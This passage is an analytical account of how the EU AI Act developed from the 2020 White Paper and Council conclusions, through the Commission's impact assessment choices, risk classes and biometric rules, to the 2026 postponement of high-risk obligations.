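Petitjean (2020), in *Post-pandemic recovery must give a strong focus to digital sector*, reported that the Commission was preparing to postpone its follow-up to the White Paper from the last quarter of 2020 to the first quarter of 2021. The Dutch government opposed the delay in a paper of 26 May, two weeks before the Council approved its conclusions. It considered the plans to promote AI and the plans to regulate it equally essential. The Commission missed the later date as well.

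In its comments on the White Paper at the end of June, Germany objected that the two-part test would leave out dangerous uses of AI in sectors not on the list. It wanted a finer scale of risk than a single high-risk class.

In October, Denmark and 13 other countries, including France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, published a joint paper with a different emphasis. They favoured self-regulation, voluntary labelling and technical standards as a supplement to existing law, and wanted the high-risk class to be an exception. The Dutch government had earlier signed a call for quick action, which is compatible with wanting few rules.

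The EU's Counter-Terrorism Coordinator, who advises the Council and follows how the EU carries out its counter-terrorism policy, also objected. In *Contribution of the EU CTC regarding the Commission communications* (8 July 2020), the coordinator complained that the Commission's digital package treated internal security as "a poor relative". The White Paper mentioned facial recognition and predictive policing mainly to illustrate bias, and its criteria would put nearly all police uses of AI in the high-risk class. The coordinator pointed out that facial recognition, if sufficiently regulated, could also help find missing people or identify terrorists at borders. The complaint was about the Commission's papers, not the Council's conclusions, though the conclusions' paragraph on biometric data also emphasises risk.

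### The two texts of October 2020

At a summit on 1 and 2 October, the European Council asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI. This request was more specific than the ministers' June conclusions, which had not mentioned a high-risk class. Governments on both sides could support it because a clear definition could be broad or narrow, and companies would benefit from knowing in advance whether the rules applied to them.

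The second text was the German Presidency's conclusions on fundamental rights and AI, which 26 delegations supported or did not oppose. A dispute over "gender equality", rather than over how to regulate AI, blocked unanimity. Negotiators had tried to find acceptable wording. The Council of the EU's *Conclusions on the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2020), a draft of 24 September with tracked changes, already replaces "gender-based" violence with "domestic" violence. Ambassadors then discussed the text on 5, 7 and 21 October without resolving the objection.

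The German Presidency's *Presidency conclusions* (Council of the EU, 2020) came closer to demanding legislation than the June conclusions had. The Presidency wrote that AI systems must meet "specific requirements" in their design, development and use, and that clear legal requirements had to precede any use of facial recognition or mass surveillance by authorities. It also saw benefits for the police, for example in analysing data and searching for evidence. But it left open whether existing law needed changing. A delegation that "did not object" may also have had little enthusiasm for the details.

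### Was regulation necessary?

The ministers had asked for regulation only where necessary and had left the Commission to judge what that meant. Its reasoning appears in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), a study of the likely effects that accompanied the proposal. The Commission compared five options with doing nothing:

| Option | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | A voluntary label for AI of any kind |
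| 2 | Separate laws for particular uses or sectors |
| 3 | One law with binding requirements for high-risk AI |
| 3+ | Option 3 plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI |
| 4 | One law with the same binding requirements for all AI |

The Commission chose option 3+, a binding law. One argument for such a law was that existing safety rules did not cover software sold on its own, except in medical devices, and had been written for products that stay the same after sale. Among respondents to the White Paper consultation, only 16% of small and medium-sized companies and 2% of academic and research institutions thought existing law was enough. Respondents chose to reply, so these figures do not measure opinion in general.

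The Commission also argued that AI might sell less well without regulation. In June 2020, the month of the conclusions, IBM stopped developing and selling facial recognition after claims that such systems discriminated, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. The Commission feared similar reactions against software for recruitment or lending. The example can also support the case against regulation, because the companies changed course under public pressure before any AI law existed. But the Commission thought such pressure could lead member states to pass differing rules if the EU did nothing.

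Cost was the main reason for not regulating all AI systems. The European Commission estimated that an average system cost €170,000 to develop and that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000. If 5% to 15% of systems were high-risk, the total cost of meeting the requirements would be €100 million to €500 million in 2025, compared with a maximum of about €3 billion if the law covered all AI. These figures exclude the costs of proving compliance and of human oversight, which could cost each user another €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The lower estimate also depends on the assumed share of high-risk systems, which the legislators had not yet settled.

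### Why did the label disappear?

The ministers' wording had allowed for a label in place of binding rules or alongside them, and the Commission considered both.

Under Option 1, an EU law would have created only the voluntary label. Suppliers that joined would have had to meet the five requirements from the White Paper, assess their own systems and register their commitment with a national authority. The authority could have checked them later, suspended the label and imposed fines for serious or repeated breaches.

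The label's weakness was that suppliers of the most dangerous systems could stay out. A company with a poorly tested recruitment tool has little reason to apply for a label that would oblige it to do more testing. The Commission accepted that the label might become so popular that every supplier needed it, but could not count on this. It also expected some governments to find a label inadequate and pass their own laws. It judged the label no better than doing nothing on three of its four objectives: safety and rights, legal certainty, and enforcement. It saw a partial improvement only on the fourth, a single market for trustworthy AI.

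The other possibility was to combine binding rules for high-risk AI with a label for the rest, as the White Paper had proposed. The Commission rejected this for more practical reasons. The scheme might be too complex and expensive for small companies, and standards for so many kinds of low-risk software would take a long time to write. Buyers might also confuse the label with the CE mark, which high-risk AI systems would carry to show that they meet EU requirements. In the consultation, 50.5% of respondents found a label useful or very useful, while 34% disagreed.

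Codes of conduct replaced the label, in Article 69 of the proposal and Article 95 of the final Act. Industry associations or individual companies can write codes that apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to less risky systems. A code can also cover subjects that the binding requirements leave out, such as environmental sustainability or accessibility for people with disabilities. The codes are voluntary, as the label would have been, but they are less useful to buyers because they involve no common quality mark and, under the Commission's plan, no public authority would approve them.

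The EU now has a voluntary code with labels for AI-generated content, but it is unrelated to the quality label of 2020. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary 'Code of Practice' to help label content* (2026), the Commission published the code on 10 June 2026 to help companies meet their legal duty to identify such content. The code includes icons to mark deepfakes and other artificial material, whereas the 2020 label would have shown buyers that an AI system met a quality standard.

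### From a risk-based approach to classes of risk

The request for regulation by risk fared best. The AI Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could cause and sets different rules for each class:

| Class | Example | Rules | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Certain kinds of social scoring | Prohibition | Article 5 |
| High risk | Software that ranks job applicants | Requirements before sale and during use | Articles 6 to 27, Annexes I and III |
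| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Duty to inform people | Article 50 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Voluntary codes of conduct | Article 95 |

The legislators dropped the White Paper's two-part test. Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an independent safety check under the EU laws in Annex I. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The White Paper's example of hospital appointment scheduling is not in Annex III, so it would normally not be high-risk, as the Commission had intended in 2020.

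The AI Act lists recruitment software as high-risk in its annex. This settled the argument left open in paragraph 23, in favour of governments that considered existing discrimination law insufficient. The supplier must examine its training data for bias (Article 10) and design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14). An employer that uses the software must, among other duties, assign competent staff to oversee it (Article 26).

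Governments that preferred a narrow high-risk class won a concession when the Council added a filter to the high-risk list in its negotiating position. Ministers approved that position on 6 December 2022, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts its position on artificial intelligence legislation*. The final version of the filter, in Article 6(3), exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, so a tool that converts CVs into a standard format might be exempt, while one that scores the applicants would not be.

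Articles 51 to 56 of the Act, which deal with general-purpose AI models, have no counterpart in the June conclusions or in the Commission's proposal. These models can perform many different tasks, and they are difficult to classify by use because their makers do not know what every customer will do with them. The articles impose extra duties on the makers of models that pose systemic risks.

The ministers had asked for more than one proposal, and the AI Act was the first of three planned measures. The second was a revision of product safety laws. The third, on liability, only partly succeeded. The EU updated its general product liability law in 2024, but the Commission withdrew a separate proposed directive on AI liability in 2025 after the Council and the Parliament failed to agree on it.

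### Biometrics

In June 2020 the ministers asked only for special attention to facial recognition and other biometric data. Many respondents to the consultation on the White Paper made stronger demands. On remote biometric identification in public spaces, 28% wanted a general ban, another 29.2% wanted specific EU guidelines or legislation before anyone used it, and only 6.2% saw no need for further rules.

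The European Commission rejected a complete ban because it would have prevented the police from using the technology even against an imminent terrorist threat. It also rejected relying on the ordinary high-risk requirements. These concern the system's quality, and an accurate, well-documented system can still be used to follow people who attend a demonstration.

The result is a prohibition with exceptions. Article 5(1)(h) forbids the police to use remote biometric identification in real time in publicly accessible spaces, except for three purposes:

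- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a terrorist attack or another specific and imminent threat to life;
- finding suspects in serious crimes listed in Annex II.

Even then, the police normally need prior permission from a court or an independent authority, and the member state must have passed a law allowing such use. The Parliament had voted in 2023 for a ban without exceptions, but the Council wanted to keep them. The Parliament did secure further bans, which stop companies from building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV (Article 5(1)(e)), and employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons (Article 5(1)(f)).

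Point 1 of Annex III classifies most other remote identification as high-risk, including searches of recorded footage, but excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. A fingerprint lock on a phone is therefore not high-risk, although the ministers' broad wording had literally covered it.

The Counter-Terrorism Coordinator's prediction was partly right. Annex III includes several police uses, such as assessing the reliability of evidence, but the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for national security.

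### Which Council texts did the Commission cite?

The ministers' requests resemble much of the Act, but so does the White Paper, which came first. Citations offer a way to test whether the Commission treated the June conclusions as a mandate. In the impact assessment's account of the political background, the European Commission listed four texts from the Council and the European Council:

- the European Council's conclusions of October 2017;
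- the Council's conclusions of February 2019 on the coordinated plan;
- the European Council's request of October 2020 for a definition of high-risk AI;
- the German Presidency's conclusions of 21 October 2020.

The June conclusions are missing from this list and from the equivalent passage in the proposal's explanatory memorandum, where the Commission gives its reasons for the bill and names the same four texts. Elsewhere in the impact assessment, the Commission did quote the conclusions for the one request that it decided not to follow, which was for a "voluntary labelling scheme that boosts trust and safeguards security and safety". The quotation appears alongside the similar request from the 14 governments.

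The Commission may have preferred the October texts because they were newer. The European Council's request also carried more political weight, and the German text covered fundamental rights more fully. Because the Commission left out the June conclusions, it is hard to present them as the mandate for the AI Act, though they may still have had some influence.

By contrast, the explanatory memorandum to the Commission's December 2020 proposal for the Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms, cited the June conclusions as evidence of the Council's support for clear, harmonised rules. In a July policy brief, *Getting the Digital Services Act right*, Aktoudianakis (2020) had already used the paragraphs on platforms to show political demand for the law, though he attributed them to the European Council.

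The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), published on 8 October, lists the June conclusions among the documents it takes into account and asks the Commission for criteria to label AI. The Parliament went further than the ministers by using its formal power under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to request legislation, and by attaching a draft of the law it wanted.

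### The Act in late 2026

The prohibitions, including those on biometrics, have applied since February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them.

The European Commission proposed the delay in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) in November 2025. The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in May 2026. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the purpose of the delay was to have the necessary standards and support in place before the obligations took effect. The result, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

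Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates for the Act's high-risk requirements. Those for the uses in Annex III, including biometrics and recruitment, will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Until 2 December 2027, a supplier of recruitment software does not have to meet the high-risk requirements, although discrimination and data protection law still apply.

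The amendments also simplify documentation for smaller companies, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. This fits the ministers' request for proportionate rules.

The Act has become stricter in one respect. Since 2 December 2026 it has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On the same day, the duty to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable form began to apply to generative systems that were on the market before August 2026.
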